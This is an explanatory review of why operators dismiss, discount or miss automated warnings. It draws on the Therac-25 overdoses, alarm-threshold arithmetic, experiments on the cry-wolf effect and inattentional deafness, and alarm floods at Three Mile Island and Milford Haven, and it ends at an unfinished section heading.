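# How operators respond to automated warnings, and how layered-defence models explain the accidents that follow

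## Warnings, operators and layers of defence

Most machines that can hurt people have some way of warning their operators. A warning, broadly, is any signal from a machine that something may be wrong, and such signals are common in cockpits, refinery control rooms, hospital wards and cars. People often silence them, doubt them or carry on despite them. Usually this does no harm, but occasionally somebody dies. Research on the subject covers both how operators respond to warnings and how accidents happen, since a dismissed warning rarely causes harm unless there are other faults.

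The Therac-25, a computer-controlled radiation machine for treating cancer, illustrates both parts of the subject. Atomic Energy of Canada Limited (AECL) built it, and clinics in the United States and Canada installed eleven. Between June 1985 and January 1987, these machines gave six patients massive overdoses. *An Investigation of the Therac-25 Accidents* (Leveson and Turner, 1993) reconstructs the events from lawsuits and regulators' files. Leveson and Turner could not get detailed information about how AECL developed the software, and Leveson's later retelling, *Medical Devices*, adds that nobody ever officially investigated the accidents. The record of what operators saw and did is better because it rests partly on their own testimony.

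### Malfunction 54

The Therac-25 worked in two modes. In electron mode, magnets spread a fairly weak beam over the treatment area. In X-ray mode, a beam with about a hundred times the current struck a target, and a cone-shaped filter evened out the resulting X-rays. A turntable rotated the right equipment into the beam's path. If the strong beam came on with the wrong equipment in place, it reached the patient narrow and concentrated.

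When the software detected a fault, it could stop treatment in two ways. A "suspend" forced a complete reset. A "pause", for faults that the designers ranked as less serious, let the operator resume up to five times by pressing P for "proceed". Many of the messages consisted of the word "malfunction" and a number from 1 to 64, and the operator's manual did not explain the numbers. The messages were also very common, and a therapist at one clinic reported about 40 dose-rate malfunctions on some days. An operator involved in one of the overdoses testified that she had become insensitive to the messages, most of which had nothing to do with patient safety. During her training she had heard of "so many safety mechanisms" that she thought an overdose was virtually impossible.

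In March 1986 an operator in Tyler, Texas, typed "x" for X-ray when she meant "e" for electron, moved the cursor up, corrected the letter and started the beam. The machine stopped and displayed "Malfunction 54" and a treatment pause. The dose monitor showed that it had delivered 6 of the 202 units she had requested. She immediately pressed P, as operators normally did, and got the same message again. Inside the shielded room, the patient had felt something like an electric shock and was getting up from the table when the second burst came. The video monitor was unplugged that day and the audio monitor did not work. The patient died five months later. Later simulations gave possible doses of 16,500 to 25,000 rads in under a second, compared with the prescribed 180.

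The programming error behind this depended on timing. Setting the machine's magnets took about 8 seconds, and if the operator changed the mode and finished editing within that time, one part of the program moved the turntable to suit the new mode while another kept the old beam settings. Leveson and Turner found no check in the software for a mismatch between the two. The dose monitor's measuring chambers also received so much radiation that they saturated and gave a low reading, so a lethal overdose looked on the screen like the underdoses that operators saw every week.

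At a clinic in Yakima, Washington, in January 1987, AECL's preliminary measurements suggested that each attempt delivered 4,000 to 5,000 rads, so pressing the P key to resume treatment roughly doubled the dose. At Tyler, however, a single burst was enough to kill a patient. Three weeks after the first accident there, the same operator got Malfunction 54 with another patient. This time the intercom worked, and she heard him moaning and ran into the room, but the message had appeared only after the burst, and he died within three weeks. Leveson and Turner call the user interface "really a side issue" in the accidents. That seems right for the patient already on the table, but it is less clear for the next one, because the clinic did not understand the first Malfunction 54 and went on treating people for the rest of that day. AECL's engineers then failed to reproduce the fault, and the clinic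 put the machine back into service four days before the second accident.

### The missing interlock

An older model, the Therac-20, contained the same programming error but injured nobody. It had interlocks, devices that keep a machine from operating unless certain conditions hold, and separate protective circuits that monitored the beam without relying on the computer. This protection did not depend on anyone reading a message correctly. At the University of Chicago, the physicist Frank Borger noticed that fuses and breakers on his Therac-20 tripped up to three times a week whenever a new class of students began to use it. He traced the trips to unusual ways of editing the treatment data, and from there to the error in the Therac-25. On his machine, the error blew fuses and the circuits kept the beam from turning on, whereas on the Therac-25 it led to deaths.

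AECL did not duplicate all of this hardware in the Therac-25 and relied on software instead of the rest. Its safety analysis of March 1983 excluded programming errors, but put the chance of the computer selecting the wrong energy at 1 in 100 billion. Leveson and Turner found no justification for this figure in AECL's report.

Regulators had a chance to deal with the P key before the Tyler deaths. In July 1985 an operator in Hamilton, Ontario, repeatedly resumed treatment while the display showed "no dose"; an AECL technician later estimated that the patient received 13,000 to 17,000 rads. Canada's radiation protection bureau then asked for dose-rate faults to end the treatment, but AECL only cut the number of permitted retries from five to three. It did not make the full change until the final correction plan of July 1987, which required a complete reset after any dose-measurement fault.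 The plan also replaced the cryptic codes with readable messages and added the missing hardware protection, an independent circuit that shuts the beam off after a single high pulse. Engineers have applied the wider lesson about hardware less consistently. In 2017, Leveson wrote in *The Therac-25* that where engineers still use hardware backups, software often controls them.

### Kinds of warning

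People use "warning" for several different things, and it helps to keep them apart.

Two industrial standards, ISA-18.2 and IEC 62682, define an alarm as an audible or visible signal of a malfunction, deviation or abnormal condition "requiring a timely response", as quoted in *When is an alarm not an alarm*, an explainer by the consultancy exida. The requirement for a response is the most important part of the definition, because it excludes messages that are merely informative. exida blames overloaded alarm systems partly on control rooms that use the alarm display for everything an operator might need to know. By this definition, many of the Therac-25's messages were doubtful alarms, since the only response operators had learned was to press P.

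An inconsistency warning shows that two pieces of data disagree, but not which one is wrong. A self-checkout till gives this kind of warning when the weight in the bagging area does not match the item just scanned. The Therac-25 had a similar check, which compared the values the operator had set by hand in the treatment room with those entered at the console, and blocked treatment until they matched. Operators complained that entering the values twice took too long, so before the first installation AECL let them copy the treatment-room values to the console with the return key. When they did this, the check compared each value with its own copy and was unlikely to find a mismatch.

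Automated guidance is an instruction or advice on what to do, such as a satnav's "turn left". It differs from a warning because the machine has already used the evidence to choose a recommended action, and the person may never see that evidence.

### Where to set the threshold

An alarm typically sounds when a sensor reading, such as smoke density, passes a threshold. But safe and dangerous conditions can produce the same reading, since burnt toast and a smouldering sofa both make smoke. Raising the threshold therefore leads to more misses, when the alarm stays silent during a real fire, and lowering it leads to more false alarms. To reduce both, the designer needs a better sensor or a second source of evidence.

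A little arithmetic explains why designers who fear misses choose a low setting. Suppose that a miss costs *M*, a false alarm costs *F*, and a given reading means that the probability of a real hazard is *p*. Staying silent then costs *p* × *M* on average, and sounding the alarm costs (1 − *p*) × *F*. Sounding is the cheaper choice whenever

*p* > *F* / (*F* + *M*).

If a miss is 999 times as harmful as a false alarm, the alarm should sound whenever the chance of a real hazard exceeds 1 in 1,000. That threshold is correct on those assumptions, and designers also have an incentive to set it low, because a missed fire brings an inquiry while each false alarm takes only a few minutes of the operators' time. The result is a low predictive value, meaning that few of the warnings turn out to be true. Another weakness of the calculation is that it treats *F* as fixed, as though a false alarm had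 no effect on how people respond to the next one.

The same trade-off applies when the machine itself acts on the reading. The Therac-25's software originally cut off the high voltage only after three consecutive high readings, which took 300 milliseconds. A rule like that keeps a stray spike from interrupting a treatment, though that may not have been AECL's reason for it. But the fault behind the Tyler accidents delivered the overdose within those 300 milliseconds. In its first correction plan, in June 1986, AECL proposed a shutdown after one high reading.

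### What an operator can do

Someone who receives a warning can comply with it by taking the action it calls for, or check first by looking at another instrument or walking over to the equipment. They can also postpone dealing with it. Process plants have a formal version of this called shelving, and the International Electrotechnical Commission (IEC) standard *Management of alarm systems for the process industries* (2022) includes requirements for recording shelved alarms and procedures for reviewing alarms at shift change. Finally, the person can dismiss the warning by silencing it, overriding it or setting it aside without taking the action it calls for.

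Operators are sometimes right to dismiss a warning. On a day with 40 dose-rate messages, an operator who halted treatment and called a physicist every time would have treated very few cancer patients, and the physicist would nearly always have found no danger. Given what she could know, the Tyler operator followed ordinary practice when she first pressed the key. The outcome alone cannot show which dismissals were errors. It matters more whether the operator could tell the dangerous message from the routine ones, and she had almost no way to do so. A sheet on the side of the machine explained Malfunction 54 only as a "dose input 2" error. An AECL technician later testified that this meant a dose either too high or too low, and the display showed a low one. The camera and intercom, which might have let her check, were both out of action.

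### Safeguards and the two ways they fail

The usual terms for the rest of this subject come from the psychologist James Reason. A safeguard is one layer of defence between a hazard and the people it could harm. In *Human error*, Reason (2000) includes engineered devices such as alarms and automatic shutdowns, people such as pilots and control room operators, and procedures. Safeguards fail because of active failures and latent conditions. An active failure is an unsafe act, whether a slip, a mistake or a broken rule, by someone in direct contact with the system, and its effect is immediate and usually short-lived. A latent condition is a weakness left in the system by earlier decisions of designers, managers or writers of procedures, and it may have no effect for years until it combines with other failures. In the Therac-25, typing "x" for "e" was a trivial active failure that the operator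 corrected within seconds, while the missing interlocks and the timing error were latent conditions. Pressing P is harder to classify, because it was a single act at the controls but also standard practice on a machine that stopped all the time. Reason lists "untrustworthy alarms and indicators" among his examples of latent conditions, which would mean that much of the trouble with that keypress existed long before anyone used the console.

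### Two questions

One explanation for why people dismiss warnings is that operators learn from experience to discount a warning that is usually false. The testimony about becoming insensitive to malfunctions fits this explanation well. Another is that operators under load miss or misread warnings they would have acted on if they had understood them, and "Malfunction 54" is a very hard message to understand. A third is that a plan already under way, a senior colleague or time pressure leads people to set aside a warning they have noticed and understood. The Therac-25 record provides less support for this third explanation, and the evidence for it comes mainly from elsewhere.

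Accident models are general accounts of how accidents happen, including how small errors combine to cause them. *A review of accident models and incident analysis techniques* points out that a model's assumptions shape the procedure investigators follow, and through it their findings. In Reason's layered-defence model, better known as the Swiss cheese model, harm occurs when several safeguards fail together. Nancy Leveson's model, STAMP, treats an accident as a failure to control a system so that it stays within safe limits. This failure can arise from interactions between parts that each work as designed.

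## The view that operators discount warnings that are usually false

People who have met many false alarms tend to answer later ones slowly or not at all. Psychologists call this the cry-wolf effect, and Shlomo Breznitz used the same fable in the title of his 1980s book on false alarms. Researchers who explain dismissed warnings this way usually attribute them to the operator's judgement rather than to carelessness. Robert Sorkin and David Woods in 1985, and later Joachim Meyer, treated answering an alarm as a decision under uncertainty. The operator cannot tell whether a particular alarm is true, but knows roughly how often such alarms are true and has other work to do. On this view, an operator who ignores a warning has noticed and understood it, and has judged that it is probably not worth answering.

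### Why good detectors give mostly false warnings

From experience, operators mostly learn a warning's predictive value, the share of warnings that turn out to be true. Engineers describe the detector itself by two other figures. The hit rate, *h*, is the share of real hazards that set off a warning, and the false-alarm rate, *f*, is the share of safe checks that set one off. To get from these to the predictive value, one also needs the base rate, *b*, which is how often the hazard is present at all. True warnings make up *b* × *h* of all checks and false warnings make up (1 − *b*) × *f*, so

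predictive value = (*b* × *h*) / (*b* × *h* + (1 − *b*) × *f*).

If a hazard is present in 1 check out of 10,000, a million checks will include 100 hazards. A detector that catches 99% of hazards and gives a false alarm on only 1% of safe checks will catch 99 of them and give 9,999 false alarms on the other 999,900 checks. So 99 of its 10,098 warnings, or about 1%, will be true. If it ran one check a minute, an operator working 40 hours a week would get about 24 false alarms a week and one true alarm a month.

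Making this detector more sensitive would barely help. If it caught all 100 hazards, its predictive value would still be about 1%. To reach 50%, the designer would have to cut the false-alarm rate about a hundredfold, to 1 in 10,000. Getty, Swets and colleagues (1995) point out in *System Operator Response to Warnings of Danger* that predictive value is often low even for very sensitive detectors with very strict thresholds, because dangerous conditions are rare. For the same reason, the detector is almost always right when it stays silent, missing only one hazard in about 990,000 silent checks.

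### When a warning is worth answering

A low predictive value does not by itself justify ignoring a warning. The operator can weigh costs much as a designer does when setting the threshold. If answering costs *C*, whether or not the warning is true, and answering a true one averts a loss of *L*, then at a predictive value of *p* answering pays on average when

*p* × *L* > *C*.

If the predictive value is 1%, answering a warning costs 1 and ignoring a true one loses 1,000, then each answer averts an average loss of 10. The operator should therefore answer every warning, although 99 in 100 are false. Ignoring them would make sense only if the predictive value fell below 0.1%.

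Many people instead answer about as often as the warning is true, which psychologists call probability matching. Ellerby and Tunney's *Probability Matching on a Simple Simulated Foraging Task* describes a general tendency to spread choices across options in proportion to their chance of reward, even when this lowers the total reward. In the example, a matcher would ignore 99% of the warnings. Answering all of 10,000 warnings would avert losses of 100,000 at a cost of 10,000, for a net gain of 90,000. The matcher would answer 100 and, with no way of telling which were true, would catch about one of the 100 real hazards, for a net gain of about 900. As long as the warnings all look alike and the cost of answering stays the same, matching cannot beat the better of answering every warning or answering none, because if one warning is worth answering, so is the next.

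However, *C* is not always constant. When warnings come faster than an operator can deal with them, each answer takes time from something else that may matter more. The operator also bears *C* immediately, in delays and complaints, while *L* is a rare loss that often falls on somebody else. The Therac-25's operators were in this position, and their discounting is understandable even if a proper estimate of the harm from an overdose would have made every message worth answering.

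### What people do when they cannot check

Getty and colleagues had people use a control to keep a moving marker on target, and interrupted them with warnings of varying predictive value. Bonuses and penalties rewarded accurate tracking and fast answers to the warnings. People answered quickly when the predictive value was high and mostly slowly when it was low. In between, their answers fell into a quick group and a slow group. Manzey, Gérard and Wiczorek (2014), in *Decision-making and response strategies in interaction with alarms*, report that most answers in that experiment were quick down to a predictive value of 39%, and that most were slow at 25%. Getty and colleagues judged the participants' strategies "essentially optimal" for the bonuses and penalties on offer.

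Bliss, Gilson and Deaton (1995), in *Human Probability Matching Behaviour In Response To Alarms Of Varying Reliability*, gave 138 undergraduates a demanding coordination task and sounded alarms that were true 25%, 50% or 75% of the time. About 90% of the students responded to alarms about as often as the alarms were true, and about 10% responded to all of them or none. Bliss (1993), in *The Cry-Wolf Phenomenon*, a dissertation on what appear to be the same students, adds that the urgency of the alarm and the difficulty of the main task changed response rates only modestly.

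Group averages can make matching look more common than it is, as the first of four experiments by Manzey and colleagues shows. In a simulated chemical plant, 56 students ordered supplies by mental arithmetic while an alarm picked out containers of faulty product. They could not check whether an alarm was true. Every student's detector had a hit rate of 80% and a false-alarm rate of 40%. The experimenters varied only how common faulty containers were, so that the alarm's predictive value was 10%, 30%, 50%, 70% or 90%, depending on the group. The students practised with feedback and then learned the true figures.

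In the three groups with the least reliable alarms, the average response rates looked like almost ideal matching, although only 16 of the 35 students answered some alarms and ignored others. Another 16 ignored more than 90% of the alarms, and 3 answered nearly all of them. In the 70% and 90% groups, 16 of the 21 students answered nearly every alarm. Schuler and Yang, in *Adapting to Imperfect Automation*, found that a similar split developed among 41 students who had to discover the alarm's reliability for themselves. Alarms in their task were right 70% of the time. By the last quarter of the session, about half of 31 students were acting on nearly every alarm without checking, and the rest of the 31 almost never did. The average rate of acting without checking across all 41 students had risen from 29% to 54%, which looks like a drift towards matching even though most students had gone to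 one extreme or the other.

The students who ignored nearly every alarm in the chemical-plant experiment may have been right to do so. Manzey and colleagues gave two points for each correct decision and deducted two for each wrong one, whether it was a miss or a false alarm. When fewer than half the alarms were true, ignoring all of them was therefore the best policy, and it left more time for the arithmetic. Students with mixed strategies scored lower than they could have, perhaps because they were reluctant simply to ignore an alarm. In a real plant, where a miss might do a thousand times as much harm as a false alarm, ignoring alarms could be disastrous. The experiment cannot show whether people would adjust to such stakes. For high-risk settings where operators cannot check whether an alarm is true, Manzey and colleagues recommend requiring them to respond to every alarm, as airlines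 already do for collision-avoidance alerts.

In *Is Operators' Compliance with Alarm Systems a Product of Rational Consideration?*, Wiczorek and Manzey tested whether people ignore unreliable alarms because they have lost trust in them, apparently using the same 56 students. Students who thought the alarms were more reliable tended to answer them more often, with a correlation of 0.65, and ratings of trust did not account for this link. Trust was lowest in the 50% group, where it was hardest to predict whether an alarm was true, and somewhat higher in the 10% group, where students could be fairly sure that an alarm was false. Students' estimates of reliability were slightly too high in the 10% group and slightly too low in the 70% and 90% groups. Overall, though, they behaved more as if they were weighing the value of answering an alarm than reacting to a loss of trust.

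### When operators can check first

Most operators can check other information before they decide. In their second experiment, with 80 students, Manzey and colleagues added a button that revealed the true state of a container. Each check took about eight seconds, and students could not do arithmetic during that time. The cry-wolf effect almost disappeared. Even when 90% of alarms were false, students checked nearly all of them, and 98% of their decisions about alarms were correct. When 30% of alarms were false, students acted on more of them without checking, and only 82% of their decisions were correct. Students therefore made better decisions with the less reliable alarm, but checking slowed their other work. In the three groups with the least reliable alarms, they completed about 61 orders per session, compared with 75 in the corresponding groups of the first experiment.

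Manzey and colleagues call this over-checking. When 10% of alarms were true, ignoring an alarm earned 1.6 points on average and checking it earned 2, so each check gained only 0.4 of a point, while a completed order was worth 1.5. Many students also accepted a 10% risk of acting on a false alarm when 90% of alarms were true, but they would not accept a 10% risk of ignoring a true alarm when 90% were false, although the penalty was the same. The story about a chemical plant may have made missing a true alarm seem worse than its penalty in points, or people may generally prefer to err by following an alarm.

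Adding a task did more to bring back the cry-wolf effect than slowing the check did. In the third experiment, lengthening the check from eight seconds to about 14 reduced checking only slightly, and just three of 60 students ignored more than 80% of their alarms. In the fourth, another 60 students had the original eight-second check but also a third task. The 10% group ignored most of their alarms, and three of its 12 students ignored more than 90%. The 70% group acted on most alarms without checking, but the 30% group still checked more often than not.

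These results suggest that low predictive value does less harm than the first experiment implied, provided that operators have a good way to check warnings and time to use it. The Tyler operator had no such check. The check in the experiment was always available and always correct, which is unusual. Field studies are needed to establish whether people in wards and control rooms check as diligently.

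### Compliance and reliance

Meyer distinguished two ways of depending on an alarm. Compliance means acting when it sounds, and reliance means trusting that all is well while it is silent. Too much reliance is a form of automation complacency. A sensible operator would judge the two separately, complying less after false alarms and relying less after misses. With the 1-in-10,000 detector, an operator has good reason to doubt any given warning but almost no reason to doubt the silence.

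Dixon, Wickens and McCarley (2006), in *On The Independence of Compliance and Reliance*, tested whether people treat the two separately. Thirty-two students tracked a target with a joystick while watching a gauge that was deliberately hard to read. They had to press a key if the gauge left its safe range, a failure that happened in 40 of 80 trials. One group worked without an alarm and another had a perfect one. A third had an alarm that gave 32 false alarms, and a fourth had one that missed 32 of the 40 failures. The students knew which kind of error to expect. In the table, sensitivity measures how well they told failures from normal readings, and higher is better.

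| Alarm | Failures signalled | False alarms | Response time (seconds) | Sensitivity |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| None | – | – | 0.82 | 3.03 |
| Perfect | 40 of 40 | 0 | 0.42 | 3.20 |
| Prone to false alarms | 40 of 40 | 32 | 1.91 | 2.04 |
| Prone to misses | 8 of 40 | 0 | 0.88 | 2.61 |

Students whose alarm was prone to false alarms did worse on the gauge than students with no alarm at all. They took 1.69 seconds to respond even to true alarms, probably because they looked at the gauge first, while students with the perfect alarm took 0.41 seconds. Misses had no such effect on compliance. Students with the miss-prone alarm responded in 0.37 seconds on the rare occasions when it sounded.

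The false alarms also seemed to weaken reliance. In the seconds before any alarm or failure, when these students could have given all their attention to the joystick, their tracking error averaged 243, compared with roughly 100 to 130 for students with a perfect alarm or none. They were evidently watching the gauge, even though their alarm never missed a failure. Dixon and colleagues suggest that false alarms are so noticeable that people come to regard the whole system as unreliable. They also raise the simpler possibility that the students were preparing for an alarm. Theirs sounded in 72 of the 80 trials, so it was reasonable to check the gauge early.

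A different design avoids that problem. Wiczorek, Meyer and Guenzler, in *On the Relation Between Reliance and Compliance*, had 60 students look for the digit 3 in blurred images. Before each image, a red or green light indicated whether the digit was there. The green light made "all clear" as visible as the alarm, and students learned after every trial whether they had been right. Raising the accuracy of the green light from 75% to 95% did not measurably change how students treated the red one. But when the red light was right only 75% of the time, students gave no weight to the green light, even though it was right 90% of the time. This is hard to explain by saying that false alarms are more noticeable. The researchers suggest that people fear causing a miss, so any sign of unreliability makes them less willing to trust an all-clear. Meyer, Wiczorek and Günzler (2014), in *Measures of reliance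 and compliance in aided visual scanning*, apparently a fuller account of the same experiment, call reliance and compliance "separate, but related" forms of trust.

Manzey and colleagues found no such spillover, though they had not designed the study to detect it. In their first experiment, students almost never intervened on a green light that was usually right, even when up to 90% of the red ones were wrong. Together, the results suggest that false alarms can reduce trust in silence, while misses do little to weaken the response to an alarm.

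Dixon and colleagues' findings are not enough to show that designers should prefer misses to false alarms. In *Dual-Task Performance Consequences of Imperfect Alerting*, Wickens and Colcombe had student pilots track a target while an alert warned of aircraft on a collision course. In one experiment the alert made 10 false alarms and 10 misses in 80 encounters, and in another it made 16 false alarms and 4 misses. The extra false alarms made pilots less compliant, but accuracy and tracking both improved. Wickens and Colcombe concluded that four false alarms per miss was justified. Their alert went off in just under half of the safe encounters, while Dixon and colleagues' alarm went off in 80% of the trials without a failure, which may explain much of the disagreement. Neither experiment attached realistic losses to a miss.

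### Alarms that state how likely the hazard is

An ordinary alarm gives the same signal for a borderline reading and an extreme one. A likelihood alarm has several levels, such as amber for "possible" and red for "probable", so operators need not treat every warning as equally likely to be true. Sorkin, Kantowitz and Kantowitz tested the idea in 1988 with people who performed a tracking task while monitoring a display of four numbers. They found likelihood alarms could help people divide their attention between the tasks without necessarily adding to the load.

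Later results are mixed. Manzey and colleagues report that likelihood alarms have improved decisions when operators have no other information. In *Investigating benefits of likelihood alarm systems in presence of alarm validity information*, Wiczorek, Balaud and Manzey found that when operators could check alarms, likelihood alarms had no advantage over ordinary ones as checking became more demanding. Wickens and Colcombe's pilots also gained nothing overall from a third alarm level. In their first experiment, it sped up responses when the tracking was easy but slowed them when it was hard, which is when help would be most useful.

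The result of that study may have been disappointing partly because the top level of the three-level alert was right about as often as the ordinary alert, so it gave pilots hardly any extra information. In the first experiment, the ordinary alert was right 78% of the time and the top level 81%. In the second, the figures were 72% and 71%. The middle level was right about half the time, so it mostly marked the cases where the pilot had to look anyway.

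Even a likelihood alarm that sorts warnings well may not change which warnings an operator should answer. Suppose that, in the 1-in-10,000 example, 60 of the 99 true warnings but only 60 of the 9,999 false ones come with a strong reading. A red alarm for strong readings would be right half the time, and an amber alarm for the rest would be right about 0.4% of the time. If missing a hazard is 1,000 times as bad as answering a warning, the operator should answer both, because any warning with more than a 0.1% chance of being true is worth answering. The operator could use the colours to decide which warning to answer first, but ignoring amber alarms would leave 39 real hazards unanswered.

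### Petrov's false alarm

On 26 September 1983, Lieutenant Colonel Stanislav Petrov was on duty at a Soviet early-warning centre when its satellite system reported the launch of an American missile, and then of four more. By his later account, the system gave the alert its highest reliability rating. Petrov correctly told his superiors that it was a false alarm. The system had apparently mistaken sunlight reflected off clouds for missile launches.

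Petrov later explained his decision more by how unlikely such an attack was than by a history of false alarms. He expected an American first strike to involve hundreds of missiles, so an attack with only five made little sense to him. He also doubted the satellite system, which was new, and ground radar had not confirmed the launches. He later put the odds that the alarm was real at about even. For most alarms, a 50% chance of a real hazard would be ample reason to act. But reporting an attack could not have stopped missiles already in flight, and if the alarm was false, the report could have led the Soviet leadership to start a nuclear war.

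## The view that operators miss or misread warnings under load

Petrov heard his alarm, understood it and had a few minutes to decide whether to believe it. But many operators whom investigators later blame for ignoring a warning may not have heard it, may not have been able to pick it out from dozens of others, or may have taken it to mean something else. On this view, these failures come from the limits of human attention and the way designers present warnings. The cry-wolf effect should make operators discount a warning that has often been false, whereas overload can make them miss even one that has never been false.

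### Alarm floods

At about 4 a.m. on 28 March 1979, a reactor at Three Mile Island, Pennsylvania, lost the pumps that supplied water to its steam generators. Pressure in the reactor rose, and a relief valve opened and then failed to close. Cooling water escaped through the valve for more than two hours, and part of the core melted. A presidential commission under John Kemeny found that more than 100 alarms had gone off in the first few minutes and that the control room had no way to suppress the unimportant ones. The printer that logged the alarms fell more than two and a half hours behind. One operator, Craig Faust, told the commission that he would have liked to throw away the alarm panel, because it gave him no useful information.

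Most of those alarms were probably true. A single fault in such a plant disturbs temperatures, pressures and water levels throughout the plant, and each can cross a threshold and set off its own alarm. Alarms in a flood can therefore have high predictive value and still be nearly useless, because operators need to find the original fault and most of the alarms report its effects.

The flood of alarms was only part of the problem at Three Mile Island. A light on the panel went out when the control system sent the relief valve a signal to close, whether or not the valve closed, so the operators believed it was shut when it was open. Gauges that could have shown them the error were behind the main panel. With fewer alarms, the operators might have had more time to doubt the light, but it would still have been misleading.

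At the Texaco refinery in Milford Haven, Wales, an electrical storm disturbed the plant on the morning of 24 July 1994. Operators struggled with the upset for about five hours before some 20 tonnes of hydrocarbons escaped and exploded. *The explosion and fires at the Texaco Refinery, Milford Haven*, a case summary by Britain's Health and Safety Executive, lists too many alarms among the causes and concludes that they made the operators' response less effective. It also lists three causes that fewer alarms would not have fixed: screens that gave no overview of the process, poor maintenance, and attempts to keep the unit running when the staff should have shut it down.

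Even a diligent operator may be unable to keep up with a flood of alarms. Suppose each alarm takes 30 seconds to read, understand and answer, so an operator can deal with 20 in ten minutes. If 100 arrive in those ten minutes, 80 are still waiting at the end. An operator who takes them in order will reach the last one about 40 minutes after it sounded. To reach it sooner, the operator must skip others without reading them, and so without knowing whether they matter.

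Industry guidance sets limits on alarm rates to keep the load on operators manageable. EEMUA 191, a guide from the Engineering Equipment and Materials Users Association in Britain, rates an average of less than one alarm every 10 minutes in steady operation as very likely to be acceptable, and more than one a minute as very likely to be unacceptable. In the 10 minutes after a major upset, fewer than 10 alarms should be manageable, while more than 100 will probably lead the operator to abandon the alarm system. ISA-18.2, in its 2016 edition, and IEC 62682 use similar figures. They give about 6 alarms an hour for each operator as likely to be acceptable and about 12 as the most an operator can manage. More than 10 alarms in 10 minutes counts as a flood, and floods should take up less than 1% of the time. These limits are rules of thumb that count every alarm as the same amount of work, although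 one may need a single keypress and another half an hour of diagnosis.

### Predicting who will cope

Amazu, Mietkiewicz and colleagues (2025), in *Managing the unexpected*, tested whether ordinary control-room records could predict how well an operator would handle alarms. They had 92 people, mostly master's students in chemical engineering, run a simulated formaldehyde plant through three faults. Only the hardest fault, which threatened to overheat the reactor, produced an alarm flood. The researchers split the participants into four groups of 23. One group had no support, and another had a system that filtered out non-critical alarms. A third had the filter and on-screen procedures, and the fourth had both, plus an AI assistant that detected the fault early, described its likely consequences and listed the recovery steps.

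Using data from 87 participants, the researchers built a statistical model to predict which runs would fail. It correctly identified 78% of the failures, and 84% of the runs it predicted would fail did fail. The number of alarms was the best single predictor, followed by which of the three faults the participant faced. How quickly people first reacted did not predict failure.

This fits the load explanation, but the alarm count is an awkward predictor because it covers the whole run, including alarms that went off because participants responded badly. In the flood, failure meant reaching the reactor's highest temperature alarm, which presumably added one to the count. The flood also came with the hardest fault, so the effects of the two are difficult to separate. When Amazu and colleagues added participants' ratings of their own workload and understanding of the situation to a second type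 of model, those ratings predicted failure and the alarm count dropped out of the model. That would make sense if alarms cause failures by overloading people, but people who have just lost control of a reactor may also rate their understanding of it poorly.

The two models disagree about which support helped most in the flood. The table shows the chance of success that each gave.

| Support | First model | Second model |
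|---|---|---|
| None | 22% | 31% |
| Filtered alarms | 52% | 38% |
| Filtered alarms and on-screen procedures | 36% | 43% |
| Both of these and an AI assistant | 31% | 45% |

Direct comparisons between the groups are more informative. In the flood, participants with filtered alarms failed significantly less often than those with no support, although the number of alarms recorded was about the same. They also silenced and acknowledged more alarms, so silencing an alarm was not a sign of neglect in this experiment. The AI assistant helped people recover faster from the two easier faults but made no measurable difference to how often they failed in the flood.

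### Alarms that pilots do not hear

In December 1972, the crew of Eastern Air Lines Flight 401 were busy with a burnt-out landing gear light while their aircraft sank towards the Florida Everglades. The cockpit recorder picked up the chime that sounded when the aircraft left its selected altitude, but nobody mentioned it. The crash killed 101 people. Psychologists use the term "inattentional deafness" for a failure to notice an audible sound while attending to something else.

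Frédéric Dehais and his colleagues in Toulouse have studied whether pilots miss warnings under load. In one of the group's early papers, *Missing critical auditory alarms in aeronautics*, Labedan, Menant and colleagues had 14 pilots land in a flight simulator. A landing gear alarm sounded while the pilots were coping with windshear, a sudden change in the wind. Eight did not report the alarm afterwards, and seven of those eight continued the landing when they should have abandoned it.

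*Failure to Detect Critical Auditory Alerts in the Cockpit* reports an experiment in which 28 pilots each made two landings, one with an alarm alone and one with the alarm and windshear. Every pilot noticed the alarm without windshear, but with windshear, 11 (39%) did not report it or did not react properly. Since the same pilots noticed the alarm in the easier landing, neither poor hearing nor a general habit of ignoring alarms can explain the difference.

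Experience seemed to help, since only three of the 11 pilots who missed the alarm had made the easier landing first. If half the pilots started with each landing, 8 of the 14 who met windshear first missed the alarm, compared with 3 of the 14 who made the easier landing first. The earlier paper also reported 8 of 14, so the two papers may share some pilots and should perhaps not count as separate confirmations. Because the alarm sounded only once, it is also possible that some pilots heard it, dealt with the wind and forgot it by the debriefing.

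Experiments with repeated sounds reduce that problem. In *Inattentional deafness to auditory alarms*, 13 pilots in a moving simulator missed 57.7% of the alarms when the flying was difficult. Callan, Gateau and colleagues (2018) ran a similar experiment in a light aircraft, reported in *Disruption in neural phase synchrony is related to identification of inattentional deafness*. Thirteen pilots and student pilots flew for about an hour while some 900 chirps played in their headsets, clearly audible even at full throttle. They were asked to press a button for one kind of chirp, which played about 180 times. During the flight, an instructor simulated engine failures and sent them to find a grass airstrip that was hard to see from the air. On average they missed 38% of the target chirps, with individual rates from about 16% to 65%. The misses tended to come when the aircraft was manoeuvring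 more.

The 38% miss rate is probably too high for pilots in general. Callan and colleagues left out five other participants because of equipment failures, noisy recordings or too few misses to analyse, and excluding people who missed few chirps raises the average. The chirps also had no bearing on the flight, so a pilot practising an engine-out landing had good reason to neglect the button-pressing task and might attend more closely to a real alarm.

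Recordings of brain activity help to distinguish pilots who did not hear a sound from those who chose not to answer it. In both experiments, the brain's early response, about a tenth of a second after the sound started, was weaker when the pilot missed the sound. That is too early for the pilot to have judged whether that particular sound was worth answering. But a pilot who had already stopped listening for the chirps might show the same weak response, so the recordings cannot rule out an earlier decision to concentrate on flying.

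Researchers also disagree about the cause. Giraudet, St-Louis and colleagues (2015), in *P300 Event-Related Potential as an Indicator of Inattentional Deafness?*, point to growing evidence that seeing and hearing draw on a shared capacity, so a demanding visual task would leave little for an alarm. *Improving auditory alarm sensitivity during simulated aeronautical decision-making* argues from this account that people with more mental capacity, including a better working memory, should miss fewer alarms. Yet among the 13 pilots in the moving simulator, the only measure that predicted misses was visual dominance, a tendency for sight to override hearing. Working memory did not predict them. Thirteen people are too few to settle the matter, but if sight suppresses hearing at an early stage, selecting pilots for good memory would do little to reduce missed alarms.

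The laboratory evidence is also less consistent than the cockpit studies might suggest. *The unnoticed zoo*, a paper on people who fail to hear animal sounds in music, describes an experiment by Macdonald and Lavie in which 21 of 28 people noticed an unexpected tone during an easy task and only seven did during a hard one. Murphy and colleagues then found no effect of load in four experiments on hearing. Load may matter more when the competing task is visual, as flying largely is.

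### One sound, two meanings

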